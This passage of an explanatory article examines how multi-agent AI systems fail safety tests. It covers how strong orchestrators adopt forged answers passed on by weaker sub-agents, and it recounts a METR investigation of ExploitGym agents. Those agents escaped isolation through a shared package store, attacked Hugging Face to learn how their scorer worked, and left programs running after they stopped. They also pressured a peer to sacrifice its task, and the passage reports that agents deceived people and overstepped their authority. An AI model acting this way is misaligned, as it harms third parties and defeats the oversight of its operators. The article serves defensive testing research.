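| Codex, D | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, E | 0 | – | 0 | – |

In the top three rows, the strong models almost never adopted the forged answer when they read the files themselves, but they adopted it in 20 to 75 cases after delegating the reading to a weaker model. With an equally strong sub-agent, they adopted it at most once. Delegating caused no errors when the store contained no forgeries. The harm therefore came mainly from the weaker reader, and delegation alone wasn't enough to cause it.

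However, the strong models sometimes adopted forgeries even when they worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol adopted forgery C in 172 cases and D in all 180, and Claude Opus 5 adopted D in 175, so delegation could add few further errors. With forgery E, Codex gave no wrong answers, whether or not it delegated.

Wang and Mannby's subtitle describes "a break that appears only when the system is multi-agent". That is true when the system is compared with its orchestrator, but the weaker models adopted the same forgeries when they worked alone. In all three rows where the researchers tested the weaker reader, testing it alone would have revealed the danger and even overstated it, by a wide margin for forgery B. A company that tested only the orchestrator, perhaps because it makes the final decision, would have seen almost no risk. The experiment therefore strongly supports Measurement First, provided that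 the company tests each model in the job it will do.

The weaker reader's score was a poor predictor of which questions the system would fail. With forgery A in Claude Code, the system failed on only 5 of the 22 questions that the reader had failed alone, and on 15 that the reader had answered correctly. Some of this mismatch is chance, since repeated runs of the same question disagreed 13% of the time across the study.

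The orchestrator also contributed to the failures. When Claude Opus 5 read forgery B itself, it pointed out a warning sign in all 180 runs. The weaker model mentioned that sign in 96 of its 180 reports, but Opus still accepted the forged answer in 21 of those 96 cases. A model may therefore disregard a warning in a report that it would act on if it found the warning itself. In another test, models accepted a false report 85% of the time when it came as a sub-agent's result and 46% of the time when identical text came as a message from a fellow agent. To find such weaknesses, a company has to test the orchestrator on sub-agents' reports as well as on files.

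It also isn't obvious which agent is the weakest. In a separate simulation with 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol always accepted forged documents but never accepted another agent's unsupported assertions. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, accepted 8% of the forged documents and 51% of the assertions. Across all the models, those that accepted fewer forged documents tended to accept more unsupported assertions. The invoice company therefore can't rely on a general ranking of models to choose which one should read documents from outside.

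Errors can also be reduced without replacing the weak reader. In a small test with 40 runs per version, the number of wrong answers fell from 15 to 3 when the sub-agent had to quote the original record, to 1 when a checker was told that the files might be unreliable, and to 0 when the orchestrator had to read the record itself. Wang and Mannby forced the orchestrators to delegate, so their figures don't show how often such errors would occur in everyday use. The attack also failed in a code repository, where the orchestrator could easily check a claim.

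### What 1,200 connected agents did

Agents can also become a combined system without anyone deciding to connect them. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a program by using a particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

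An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks in ExploitGym are impossible, and many of the agents on the message board had been assigned one of them. They soon worked out how to produce the answers without breaking into anything, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not checking transcripts this way, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

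Some of what the agents did would have been impossible for a lone agent. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so it can't see how the scorer treats the submission. On the message board, agents left behind small programs that reported to the others after the agents themselves had stopped. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task. One volunteer agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself, though it still had a very large budget left. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

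METR believes the group of agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But the group did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR also couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

The group also influenced what agents were willing to do. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Occasionally the group held agents back. An agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the others first, and dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be social engineering.

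Tests of single agents could have revealed part of the danger. In a progress report from before the incident became public, METR (2026) found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Individual agents also took some of the decisive steps. One found working credentials for Hugging Face and, a day later, the first way to extract data from its servers. But a test of one agent on an impossible task would not have shown hundreds of agents dropping their own work within hours to exploit that discovery.

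An end-to-end test would have helped only if the testers had known what the whole system included. OpenAI thought it was running separate agents. It had replaced the package store on 6 July after earlier agents misused it, but agents were communicating through the new one within a day of the experiments restarting. Whether agents are isolated depends on the connections between them, which a developer has to check separately from how each agent behaves.

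It remains unclear how much the group changed the agents. METR had transcripts only from agents that used the message board, so it couldn't compare them with similar agents that never found it. It also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, but found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

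The investigation did not cover the origin of the behaviour. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases. If that explains the incident, a developer might detect the tendency by giving one agent a fake message board with scripted messages from supposed colleagues. Such a test would miss the behaviour if it developed only through days of exchanges among hundreds of agents. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to run the same model alone, with a fake board, and in a real group, and compare the results.
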